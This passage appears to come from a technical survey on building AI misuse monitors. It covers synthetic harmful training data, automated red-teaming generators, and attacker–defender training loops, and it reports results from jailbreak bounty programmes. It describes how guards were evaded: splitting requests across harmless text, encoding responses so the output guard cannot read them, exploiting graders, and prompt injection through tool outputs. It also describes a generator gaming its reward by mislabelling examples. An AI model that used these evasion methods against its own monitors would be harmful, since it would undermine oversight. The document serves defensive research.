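One way to change the input but keep its label is to start from a request that is certainly harmful and alter only the protected model's internal response to it. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) does this to prepare a defence for unseen jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or wrap a harmful request so that the model answers it. The method uses no examples of jailbreaks. It takes activations recorded while a model refuses plain harmful requests and shifts them to simulate those that a successful jailbreak would produce.

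The shifts build on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), which perturbs an early layer of a model to change later activations as much as possible. Some of these perturbations override safety training. An unofficial summary on the site Papernotes gives the simulated activation as $h + Rv$, where $h$ is the activation during refusal, $v$ is a learned direction and $R$ is a fixed size.

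Training alternates between an inner step that looks for varied shifts and an outer step that trains a small function to push the shifted activations back towards refusal without changing harmless ones. This defence changes the model's behaviour, so it is not a monitor, but a developer could use the simulated activations as harmful examples to train a probe. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak. As training went on, the simulated activations aligned more closely with the directions of real jailbreak activations.

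These are better tests of novelty than RigorLLM's, because the defence had seen none of the attacks. But the attacks are new only in their framing, since the developer already had plain requests for the same harms. False alarms may be substantial, since Papernotes gives refusal rates of 16% to 23% on harmless prompts chosen to look borderline. Like RigorLLM's embeddings, some of the simulated activations may not correspond to any text that a user could type. Papernotes also lists encoded text and ciphers among the real attacks that straight-line shifts might never reach.

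## Having a language model write harmful examples from a policy

A developer can describe the harm in words and ask a language model to write examples of it, instead of building a score for harm. The examples are readable, each one comes with a category, and generating 100,000 takes little more human effort than generating 100.

### From a policy to examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic set out to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. One version classes acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. They turn the constitution into training data in four steps.

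1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, writes requests for every category.
2. The same model writes responses to those requests.
3. Another language model removes accidental refusals.
4. Automatic transformations vary the texts through translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.

The transformations are meant to preserve meaning, so each variant keeps the label of its original. When Sharma and colleagues used more transformations, the guards generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. More training data and larger guards also helped.

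Other developers start from a taxonomy, which spreads the examples more evenly. For *Granite Guardian*, a family of guards from IBM, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) divided four broad kinds of harm into 13 subcategories and then into narrower topics, and had two models write requests for each topic, five at a time. The models then disguised the requests using 24 strategies, sometimes one at a time and sometimes three at random. Their instructions were to keep the harmful information requested exactly the same, so this step adds new framings but no new harms.

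In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues at Ant Group (2026) built guards for AI agents, which can run code and use tools. They gave the definition of each of the 185 narrow risk variants in their taxonomy to 74 open models.

### Harmless examples from the same process

A guard trained on weapons requests and ordinary chat could learn to flag all chemistry, including harmless chemistry. To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues also generated harmless chemistry text, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Adding all three to a fixed pool of harmless text improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, and leaving out any one of them made the guards worse.

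Training on harmless examples can raise recall because false alarms determine the threshold. If the guard learns to give ordinary chemistry questions lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold without flagging more of them. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also cut false alarms by adding the harmless categories that the previous guard had wrongly flagged and retraining.

Padhi and colleagues generated ten kinds of harmless requests that look harmful, such as ones with a violent-sounding figure of speech. They collected responses to each request with a note telling the model to comply, a note telling it to refuse, and no note. The guard's training data therefore includes refusals of harmless requests, which should make the guard less likely to treat a refusal as a sign of harm.

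Li and colleagues had each generator write harmful and harmless requests in pairs that share surface features. For example, a request to forge a sick note might be paired with one asking how to get a genuine note from a clinic. They removed near-duplicates within each label but kept similar pairs with opposite labels, since these show most precisely where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. Karne's guard relied on style, and matching the pairs helps prevent this.

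### One label for a whole response

Sharma and colleagues trained two guards on their data, an input guard that reads the user's request and an output guard that reads only the response. A user could set up a code that makes the response unintelligible without the request, so they also trained the input guard to flag attempts to do this.

The output guard has to decide after every token whether to stop the response, but each training label covers a whole response. If $z_t$ is the guard's raw score after token $t$ and $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability, its prediction during training is

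$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k).$$

The loss compares $p_t$ with the label at every token. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Early on, every token contributes to learning, which keeps training stable. Later, the prediction depends on the highest score so far. This matches how the guard is used, since one high score ends the response.

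Using one label for every token causes a problem when harm appears late. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the predicted probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%. When Cunningham and colleagues later trained probes on similar data, they gave each token's loss a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

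$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens. If this average is −3 in the harmless opening and +2 in the harmful part, a token in the opening gets less than 1% of the weight of a later one. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a wholly harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the tokens that the probe found most suspicious. Using both the averaging and the weighting gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone.

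### Paying people to break the guards

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. The test used ten weapons-related questions. A language model compared each answer with a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average.

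The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

The most successful participants reworded requests until they looked innocent, or got very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants mainly exploited the grading. This is only partly reassuring, because an innocent-looking request that still gets some harmful detail is the kind of input a monitor tends to miss.

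The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for real use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system, for chemical weapons only, with smaller guards, more categories of harmless content and more transformations. The success rate of attacks built with transformations kept out of training fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and by 3.4 points on user conversations about chemistry. The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model.

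Those results came from automated attacks, and nobody in the bounty programme had tried to break the second system. The attacks used new framings, but they all concerned ten questions about a harm that the constitution describes in detail.

### What later attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a version of the older two-guard design at a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless chats. This time the attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. On all eight target questions, these jailbreaks drew out at least half the detail that the unprotected model gave. The protected model and the questions had changed since the first programme, so the lower refusal rate may not be the only reason the attacks succeeded, but the earlier result did not hold for a version that people could use.

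Some attackers scattered a request in pieces through a longer harmless text. Others had the protected model disguise its response so that it made sense only next to the request, which the output guard did not receive. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output guards with one "exchange" guard that reads the response together with the request. They used a standard input guard on whole exchanges and needed no new kind of training example. The weakness had come at least partly from what text the guards received, so generating more examples for the old design might not have fixed it.

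An exchange guard takes more compute to run, so the next design puts a smaller guard in front of it. In the final system, a probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a guard, and the system combines the two scores. An attack counts as high-risk if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attackers' queries | Compute (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
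|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-guard design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange guard | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of high-risk attacks are so small. At the older design's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps.

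The table also shows that most of the fall in refusals came before the change of architecture. Refusals fell from 0.38% of traffic in 2025 to 0.05% with the final system, but the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues retested it.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody had found one for the two-guard sequence during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

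Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in their final system on about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges and found that using more did not help. The probe and the guards learned from the same kind of data, but the probe's scores agreed less with a guard's than two guards' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a guard also worked better than combining two guards, so at that point pairing the probe with a different kind of classifier helped more than training it on extra examples.

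### When the generator refuses

Anthropic could use a model that rarely refuses, but most developers have to use models trained not to write harmful text. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *HarmAug* while making training data for a guard model small enough to run on a phone. When they directly asked Google's Gemma 1.1 2B for a harmful instruction, it wrote one 13% of the time. Changing how they set up the request raised this to 97%.

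Refusals waste computation and distort the data. Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 mild examples and 1,000 severe ones, and the generator refuses 10% of the mild requests and 95% of the severe ones. The dataset then contains 900 mild examples and 50 severe ones, so the severe share is about 5% instead of half. The developer may not notice if the total looks large enough. Repeating the requests until each category has 1,000 examples restores the balance, but the severe requests that the generator accepts may be the least severe ones.

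Softened examples are harder to spot because they look like successes. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that a generated attack obtains a harmful response from a helpful-only model, and warn that low-quality attacks can make a guard worse. A developer without such a model could try a base model, which has had no safety training. Lee and colleagues included a base model among the six generators they tested, and its results were close to those of most of the others. The smallest generator, Gemma, gave the best ranking performance.

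Gemma generated 100,000 instructions, prompted each time with examples from the existing training set WildGuardMix. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful response to each instruction, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the results. The small guard model, which has 435 million parameters, was then trained on both WildGuardMix and the new data. The results below show how its AUPRC changed compared with training on WildGuardMix alone, or on WildGuardMix with simple random word edits added.

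| Test set | WildGuardMix only | With random word edits | With generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.787 | 0.839 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

Average F1 rose only from 0.727 to 0.736. Nearly all of the gain is on the first two test sets, which come from different sources than the training data. On WildGuardMix's own test prompts, the generated instructions made the guard slightly worse. This pattern is consistent with the new text broadening what the guard can recognise. But crude word edits achieved half the average gain, so much of the gain may come from making the guard less sensitive to particular wording.

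### Favourite phrasings

A model that answers the same prompt thousands of times tends to repeat itself. As Lee and colleagues increased their synthetic data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, each addition helped less, and they suspect this was because the examples were redundant. When they grouped the instructions by similarity, they found 65 clusters in the original data and 332 after adding their synthetic instructions. This suggests more variety, though a larger dataset would probably form more clusters anyway.

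Li and colleagues made the most effort to avoid repetition. They used 74 generators and ran a second round in which each generator saw harmful examples from the first, with at most one seed example for each combination of generator and risk. They then kept about 1,000 of the new texts per risk, balanced so that no generator dominated, and translated the data into 132 languages, producing about 935,000 requests and 274,000 responses.

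It is not clear how much of this effort was necessary. Training on both rounds of generation instead of one changed F1 by less than two points on every test. No experiment compared 74 generators with a handful, and the extra generators may add little variety because models trained on much of the same internet text may share many habits.

### Labels that follow from the prompt

A generated text may not match the label the developer asked for, whether that label is harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues had a model write harmless requests as part of automated attack generation. These requests were so close to the harmful categories that they added noise to the training data, and the second system did not use them.

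Having another model or a person check the labels catches many such errors. Li and colleagues discarded every text that another model gave a different label from the intended one, then had a larger model check the rest. Padhi and colleagues had people label about 2,000 of their synthetic request–response pairs. Human labels are imperfect too, especially for disguised requests. Agreement among IBM's annotators was 0.73 on whether a prompt was a jailbreak and between 0.82 and 0.89 on the other categories.

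Filtering by agreement removes many of the difficult texts that a monitor most needs to learn, because models disagree on them. It also doesn't catch mistakes that the models share. Li and colleagues built their main benchmarks with the same pipeline as the training data, though with different prompts. The two models that had checked the training data were also among the seven that voted on the test labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their results.

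Their third benchmark, which they adapted from five public datasets, is a harder test. The largest guard's F1 fell from 97% on their own requests to 91% on this benchmark. Two thirds of the items are harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 81%, which makes the six-point drop substantial. The guard's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4% on their own benchmark and 33% on the adapted one. Some of these false alarms may be disputes about labels, because the team selected source items that each contained an identifiable risk, and the seven models later voted on which ones counted as harmless.

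Li's team also used the data to train small classifiers on the internal states of an existing guard, Llama Guard 3. On their own benchmark, F1 rose from 68% to 85% and recall from 53% to 94%, but the implied false positive rate also rose from about 2% to 23%. On the outside benchmark, recall rose from 87% to 97% and the implied false positive rate from 51% to 64%. These results don't compare the guards at equal false positive rates, so much of the improvement could come from simply flagging more inputs.

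### Harms that the policy does not name

A policy can only produce examples of harms its writers thought of. A narrow policy may even train a guard to ignore other harms. The harmless training data for the chemical-weapons guard included requests for fake identity documents and counterfeit money, because Sharma and colleagues wanted a guard only for chemical weapons. This makes sense if other monitors handle other harms, but a harm that no policy covers may get past all of them.

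The usual reply is that a developer can add a category and generate new data within days, much faster than waiting for enough real cases. Sharma and colleagues say that they adapted their guards quickly when they noticed weaknesses, without collecting data by hand. A developer can also add a harm without retraining the whole guard. Li and colleagues trained one small extra classifier on their frozen guard to detect hate speech, violence and other content that their agent policy leaves out, and the classifier came within one point of the best F1 among 13 other models. New framings can be easy to add too. Lee and colleagues found that their guard failed on requests written in a character code, but detected most of them after brief further training on 25 encoded examples.

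These updates all begin with somebody noticing the gap. A developer could avoid relying on this by training a monitor to recognise when an input fits none of its categories. Abbas and colleagues did this with a classifier that has three outputs: acceptable, unacceptable, and outside the known data. They used Llama 3 70B to write the examples for the third output. When the text was meant to come from a neighbouring subject, the prompt included known examples as a guide. For a distant subject, the model first wrote a few examples of its own to use as the guide.

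The classifier did poorly on the two sets from neighbouring harm categories described earlier, but standard methods that rely on an ordinary classifier's confidence did worse. They mistook about 90% or more of the unfamiliar texts for familiar ones. In one of the two cases, adding the third output reduced accuracy at separating acceptable from unacceptable text, which fell from 83.5% to 68.9%.

Abbas and colleagues also generated a separate set of stand-ins for each kind of unfamiliar data, so they usually knew roughly what the classifier would be tested on. In one experiment, the stand-ins were not designed to resemble the test data. A classifier trained on synthetic hate speech and mathematics problems still correctly set aside every programming problem in the test. But programming problems are very different from the online comments it was trained to classify, and a new kind of misuse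 may look much more like ordinary requests. The third output also means only "unfamiliar", so a slower labeller or a person would still have to decide which of those inputs were harmful.

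## Attack generators trained to find what a monitor misses

Developers can automate part of the search for gaps by rewarding a generator whenever one of its inputs gets past the monitor. This is a form of automated red teaming, which uses software to attack a system and find its weaknesses. In an early version published in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that drew toxic text from another.

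The generator proposes an input, the target responds, a judge scores the result, and an update makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring inputs. The target can be the protected model or the monitor. In most published work, the target is the model, but a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model may be one that the monitor already flags, so it would add little to the monitor's training data.

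### What earns a reward

A typical reward has up to three parts:

$$R(x) = \text{success}(x) + a\,\text{plausibility}(x) + b\,\text{novelty}(x).$$

When the target is a monitor with score $s(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, success means that the input is harmful and the monitor passes it:

$$\text{success}(x) = h(x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) < \tau],$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The monitor supplies its own score, but something else has to supply $h(x)$. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, use an objective of this form, and a separate language model checks that each disguised request keeps its original harmful intent. Without that check, a generator could get full reward for harmless text that the monitor rightly passes.

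Suppose there are only three successful attacks, with rewards of 8, 1 and 1. A generator that always produces the first earns 8 on average, while one that produces them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time earns 6.6. Training for the highest average reward therefore pushes the generator towards a single attack, which researchers call mode collapse. This is a serious problem for a monitor developer, because 10,000 copies of one attack are little more useful than a single copy.

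The usual plausibility term is a penalty for moving away from an ordinary language model $p_0$. The generator $p$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\text{success}(x)] - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$. The best possible $p$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{\text{success}(x)/\lambda}$, the same kind of distribution that the energy-based samplers aim for. So in theory, the penalty alone can preserve variety. If the three attacks are equally plausible, $\lambda = 3.4$ gives the 80/10/10 split, but $\lambda = 1$ gives the first attack 99.8%. A large $\lambda$ also favours ordinary text that isn't an attack at all.

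Training may not reach the best distribution anyway. A generator that learns from its own samples produces fewer and fewer alternatives to learn from as it settles on one attack. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a generator trained on this objective with a basic reinforcement-learning method ended up writing essentially one prompt. That prompt worked 98% of the time on the model the generator had trained against and 0% on nine of ten other models.

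### Rewards for novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for prompts that differ from the generator's earlier ones. The reward for an attack shrinks as the generator repeats it, which pushes the generator to try something else.

The size of this reward is hard to choose. In the example above, the novelty bonus has to exceed 7 for a new attack worth 1 to beat the familiar attack worth 8. With a bonus of 8, a new attack that works earns 9 and a new prompt that fails completely earns 8, so the generator gets nearly as much for failing.

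Experiments have found that attack generators can fail on either success rate or variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues rewarded a generator for novelty against two safety-trained models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, and it wrote varied prompts that never worked. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) used a weaker target, and 37% of the prompts worked, but they amounted to only about four distinct attacks.

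Some later methods change how the terms enter the objective. According to a comparison in *RedRFT* (2025), *DiveR-CT* (2024) measures novelty against the nearest earlier prompts and treats avoiding gibberish as a constraint, while the curiosity method includes readability in what it tries to maximise. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) builds in variety before training by starting from a dataset of separate goals, each with its own scoring criteria. An attack that works for one goal then earns little reward on an unrelated one.

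### Keeping the best attack in each cell

Quality-diversity search stores attacks in a grid. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the grid's axes can be the category of risk and the style of attack. The algorithm picks a stored prompt, has a language model alter it, and keeps the new version if it is a more effective attack than the prompt already in its cell. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the stored prompts improve.

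If the three attacks in the example fall into different cells, the archive keeps all of them, because an attack worth 1 is never compared with the one worth 8. If two share a cell, the archive keeps only the stronger one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell, which limits a grid of ten risks and ten styles to 100 prompts.

The archive is easy to inspect. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), each cell's label gives the strategy and encoding of its attack, which helps defenders see which kinds get through. But somebody has to choose the grid's axes, and a kind of harm they leave out has no cell, so the method can miss it just as a written policy can.

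### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each text with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all rewards. In the example $Z$ is 10, which gives the 80/10/10 split. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied this to red teaming with the reward

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x,y)\big]\Big)\; p_0(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

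Here $y$ is the target model's response and $p_{\text{harm}}$ is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The reward has no novelty term because proportional sampling is supposed to provide variety. The amount of variety depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If the example's rewards come from the first factor, halving $\beta$ squares them to 64, 1 and 1, which raises the first attack's share from 80% to 97%.

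To train the generator $p_\theta$, Lee, Kim and colleagues minimise the trajectory balance loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. With the correct values, the loss is zero for every attack, since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. However, a generator that produces only the first attack also has zero loss on its own samples if it has learned $Z_\theta = 8$. Nothing corrects the mistake until training includes one of the other attacks. This is why the training data also include prompts from earlier in the run and samples drawn with varying randomness.

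Kwon and colleagues remove $Z_\theta$ by comparing two samples at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) = \left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

This loss teaches the generator that the first attack should be eight times as likely as the second, without needing the total. This makes training more stable, but the generator still needs to explore, because two copies of the same attack also give a loss of zero. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference could easily be noise in the judge's scores.

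Lee, Kim and colleagues found that a GFlowNet alone worked poorly against safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn a high reward. They therefore collected every prompt generated during training that met minimum standards for success and plausibility, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the language model on them. If each of the three attacks enters the collection once, the 80/10/10 split becomes an even one. Fine-tuning raised the share of successful prompts against Gemma 2B from 12% to 85%. In the run they timed, it took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

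### Comparing the remedies

Kwon and colleagues tested several generators on the same 1.5-billion-parameter target. They drew 1,024 prompts from each generator and counted each cluster of similar successful prompts as one attack.

| Method | Prompts that worked | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Archive (Rainbow Teaming) | 66.1% | 33 |
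| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

A high success rate is evidently a poor measure of variety. Even the best method produced about 950 successful prompts that fell into 134 clusters, which means many were near-copies. Cluster counts also depend on how similar two prompts must be to share a cluster.

Much of Stable-GFlowNet's advantage comes from how it defines plausibility. The judge, Llama Guard 3, sometimes gave meaningless strings a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3. When the reward had no plausibility term, the generators converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks. With the older loss, multiplying the reward by $p_0(x)$ gave 14 distinct attacks. That factor is the likelihood of the whole prompt, which falls with every extra token, so it penalises long prompts even when they are natural. Kwon and colleagues largely avoided this problem by replacing the factor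 with a rule that sets the reward to zero if a prompt's least likely tokens are too improbable. The count rose to 67, and the pairwise loss then raised it to 108.

More varied attacks also made better training data. Kwon and colleagues trained copies of the target to refuse the attacks each method found. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks gave harmful answers to 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks gave harmful answers to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's. This is encouraging for monitors, but the experiment tested a small model's refusals, and a monitor might not benefit in the same way.

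### Rewarding a classifier's mistakes

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a generator directly against the monitor they wanted to improve, a safety classifier with 300 million parameters.

They began without reinforcement learning. They removed the 20% of training examples on which the classifier had the highest loss, since many of these were probably errors, and from the rest kept those with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard cases, had it write 10,000 new examples, and trained the classifier on them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples on which the classifier had a high loss. The results on ToxicChat were as follows.

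| Training | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but F1 fell, possibly because the old threshold no longer suited the new scores. Reinforcement learning made both measures worse, and after two rounds the classifier ranked prompts worse than it had with no generated examples.

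When Ilin and colleagues read the generated text, they found harmful prompts labelled safe and harmless ones labelled harmful. The reward favoured these errors because it was the classifier's loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the intended label. Suppose the generator writes a harmful request under the label "harmful", and the classifier gives it only a 10% chance of being harmful. The reward for this valuable example is 2.3. If the generator instead writes an obviously harmful request under the label "safe", and the classifier is 99% sure it is harmful, the reward is 4.6, twice as much. The reward for mislabelling grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer, and training on mislabelled examples pushes the classifier away from correct answers.

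A label check would remove this incentive by giving mislabelled examples no reward. But an all-or-nothing check can make it hard for learning to start. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), the attacker earns a reward only when its rewritten request stays on topic and obtains a harmful answer. An untrained attacker almost never managed both, so every attempt scored zero and provided no training signal. Reward-based training could start only after the attacker had learned from about 4,000 existing pairs of plain and disguised requests, which raised its success rate to 41%.

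### Two rounds of attack and defence

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained an attacker and a defender in turn. The defender was a model that learned to refuse attacks, rather than a monitor. The attacker started with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks. It then analysed its failed attempts, proposed new strategies and trained on its successes. The defender trained on refusals to the successful attacks and on ordinary helpful conversations.

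They tested each pair on 100 harmful goals kept out of training. The attacker had eight attempts at each goal and needed only one to succeed.

| Stage | Goals on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original attacker, original defender | 55% |
| Trained attacker, original defender | 73% |
| Same attacker, retrained defender | 4% |
| Attacker after a second round | 9% |
| Same attacker, defender after a second round | 7% |

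The first round made a very large difference. The last drop, of only two goals out of 100, could easily be chance. About a quarter of the successful strategies used fiction or role-play in the first round, but fewer than 5% did in the second, when technical or indirect wording took their place. So the attacker changed its approach when the defender improved.

Results on five attacks from outside the system are less clear. The average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but nearly all of the fall came from one attack, which went from 100% to 38%. Those two figures come from a fixed rule, whereas a language-model judge had rated most of the attack's attempts against the original defender as failures. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore depend on which scoring method is right.

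### A guard trained on changing attacks

Qi and colleagues provide more direct evidence about monitors. Their attacker keeps a growing pool of disguise strategies. For each request, it tries one strategy at a time and uses the results to choose the next, without updating a language model's weights. The guard starts as Qwen3Guard-8B and trains on the disguised requests that the attacker produces against the guard's current version.

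The guard's training set is small, with at most 500 disguised harmful requests across 20 rounds. Each round uses 25 disguised harmful requests, 225 disguised harmless ones and the plain version of each. Another language model discards any disguise that changes the task or its label, and the remaining examples keep the labels of their originals.

Average recall on nine public test sets was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. Qi and colleagues also trained guards with parts of the process removed, using the same number of examples.

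| Training attacks | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, but no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Growing pool with feedback | 95.0% |

Training on the fixed dataset gave the lowest recall, even though the dataset came from the strongest attacker. This suggests that aiming attacks at the guard's current mistakes helps. However, the comparison covers only recall, and the guards were not compared at the same false positive rate.

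That omission could matter here. Removing the disguises from the harmless training data raised recall, but the share of ordinary commonsense questions that the guard let through fell from 98.8% to 81.5%. Even the full version wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless requests in a test where they were designed to look suspicious, though the strongest rival guard flagged 41%.

In the most relevant test, Qi and colleagues applied 30 attack strategies to 100 requests. They had kept the requests, and the whole families the strategies came from, out of the entire process. A guard from early in training, when the pool held 50 strategies, missed 54% of the resulting prompts, and the final guard missed 26%. Training without feedback from the current guard raised the final miss rate to 38%, and keeping the pool fixed at 50 strategies raised it to 49%. The requests came from a standard set of harmful instructions,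 so the test doesn't show whether the guard would recognise a new kind of harm.

### When old attacks work again

Training a monitor and an attack generator together can lead them to repeat the same defenses and attacks. Suppose the monitor learns to catch attack A, the generator moves to attack B, and the monitor stops catching A as it learns to catch B. The generator can then return to A. In this cycle, the attack success rate falls after every monitor update even though the monitor never gets better overall.

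Wang and colleagues limit forgetting by retraining from the original defender each round, using stored successful attacks. Qi and colleagues include plain requests in every round and test saved attackers against saved guards from different stages. Their later guards resisted the earlier attackers better than the early guards did, which is evidence against simple cycling. Later attackers also did better against early guards, and one late attacker got past an early guard 84% of the time.

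A system can also stop improving without cycling. *FORK* (2026) alternates four attacker updates with four guardrail updates. The guardrail made most of its gains early, after which roughly a third of attacks still succeeded. New attackers gained 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points against the current guardrail, but that is only one to three extra successes on 65 test pairs, which were also used for training. It is therefore unclear whether the attackers were still improving.

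An attacker trained against several defenders at once is less able to succeed by exploiting one defender's quirks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained such an attacker at OpenAI, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The work focused mainly on prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file hijacks an AI agent. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. OpenAI used the resulting attacker to train GPT-5.6. The reported results concern the robustness of models, and a monitor trained on the same attacks might improve more or less.

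### Attacks that nobody would send

Wallace and colleagues can define a realistic attack fairly precisely because the attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, often within limits on format and length. An invalid attack receives no reward. Misuse monitoring has no such limits, since a user controls the whole request and could type anything. Realism then depends on how likely a string is, which a language model's probability for the text only roughly indicates.

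The answer also depends on who is misusing the system. In the million-request example, the monitor misses 14 of 20 rare harmful requests. A generator might find 1,000 strange inputs that fool the monitor but resemble none of those 14. Training on them could leave tail recall unchanged and even raise the false positive rate. But determined attackers also use automated tools, as the experts who broke one of Anthropic's systems did, and may well send strange inputs that no ordinary user would. For a developer worried mainly about such attackers, these inputs are worth training on.

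A developer can avoid the problem of realism by looking for failures in real traffic, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) does with a small amount of human confirmation. However, a user has to send a new kind of request before the system can learn from it. The paper also criticises an earlier system that uses an outside classifier to find a guard's gaps, because that system can't find attacks that the classifier also misses. Trained generators have the same weakness, because a generator gets no reward for finding a new kind of harm if the judge doesn't detect it.

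## Rewording and multiplying known examples

A developer can produce many versions of each known harmful example, which avoids much of the search and some of the doubt about labels. One way is to paraphrase the request. For example, a request to forge a doctor's sick note becomes a request for a clinic letter that would explain a few days off. The other way is proliferation, which applies the same strategy to different requests. If someone obtained a forged sick note by calling it a prop for a play, the generator uses the same story to request a forged parking permit or a false job reference.

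Paraphrase mainly produces new wording, though a loose paraphrase can also add a new framing, such as a hypothetical question. Proliferation applies a known framing to many requests, which can include listed kinds of harm that nobody has yet seen with that framing. Neither method is designed to invent a new strategy or a kind of harm missing from the developer's examples and lists. Both can still help a lot, because monitors miss many requests for known kinds of harm.

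### One request in three wordings

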